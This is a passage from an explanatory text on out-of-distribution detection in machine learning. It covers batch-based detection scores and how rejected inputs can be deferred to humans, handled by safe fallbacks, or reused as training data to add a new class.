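The choice requires a batch because a single image does not show how often colour and shape agree, which is what distinguishes the domains.

The bicycle-rental experiment gave a similar result. A score based on a set of winter days separated winter from the familiar seasons with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 58.2% for a score based on single inputs.

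The switch works on Colored MNIST because a robust model is available, which Müller and colleagues assumed. No such model was available for bicycle rentals, so the system could only withhold predictions.

### Where the refused inputs go

A fixed model that generalises well needs nothing extra once deployed. An adaptive model needs batches that each come from a single domain, and preferably a way to return to the original model if adaptation goes wrong. A detector is useful only if someone or something can handle the inputs it rejects.

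Hendrycks and Gimpel had medical diagnosis in mind, where a model could pass difficult cases to a doctor. In the example of 1,000 images, the ordinary detector would send 260 to the doctors. If they have time for only 100, the clinic has to raise the threshold and accept more wrong answers, or find a better detector. The doctors must also be able to judge the cases themselves, which may be difficult if the images come from a new kind of scanner.

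There is no time for a person to help a self-driving car, so it needs a fallback that is safe without a correct label, such as slowing down. Even slowing down isn't always safe, because braking hard for every strange shadow on a motorway would be dangerous.

An alarm about a whole batch needs a different response, since there is no particular input to refuse. Someone has to label a sample to find out whether accuracy has fallen, and have the authority to stop using the model in the meantime.

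Refused inputs can also become training data. If a person identifies some of them as bicycles, Lee and colleagues' method can add a class for bicycles without retraining the network. It computes the average features of the new images and updates the shared covariance matrix. With $C$ existing classes, the update is

$$\Sigma\leftarrow\frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma+\frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}$$

The system can then assign an input to the class with the nearest average, and bicycles are now one of those classes. How well this works depends on whether the old features separate bicycles from motorcycles, a distinction the network did not need to make when it learned them.
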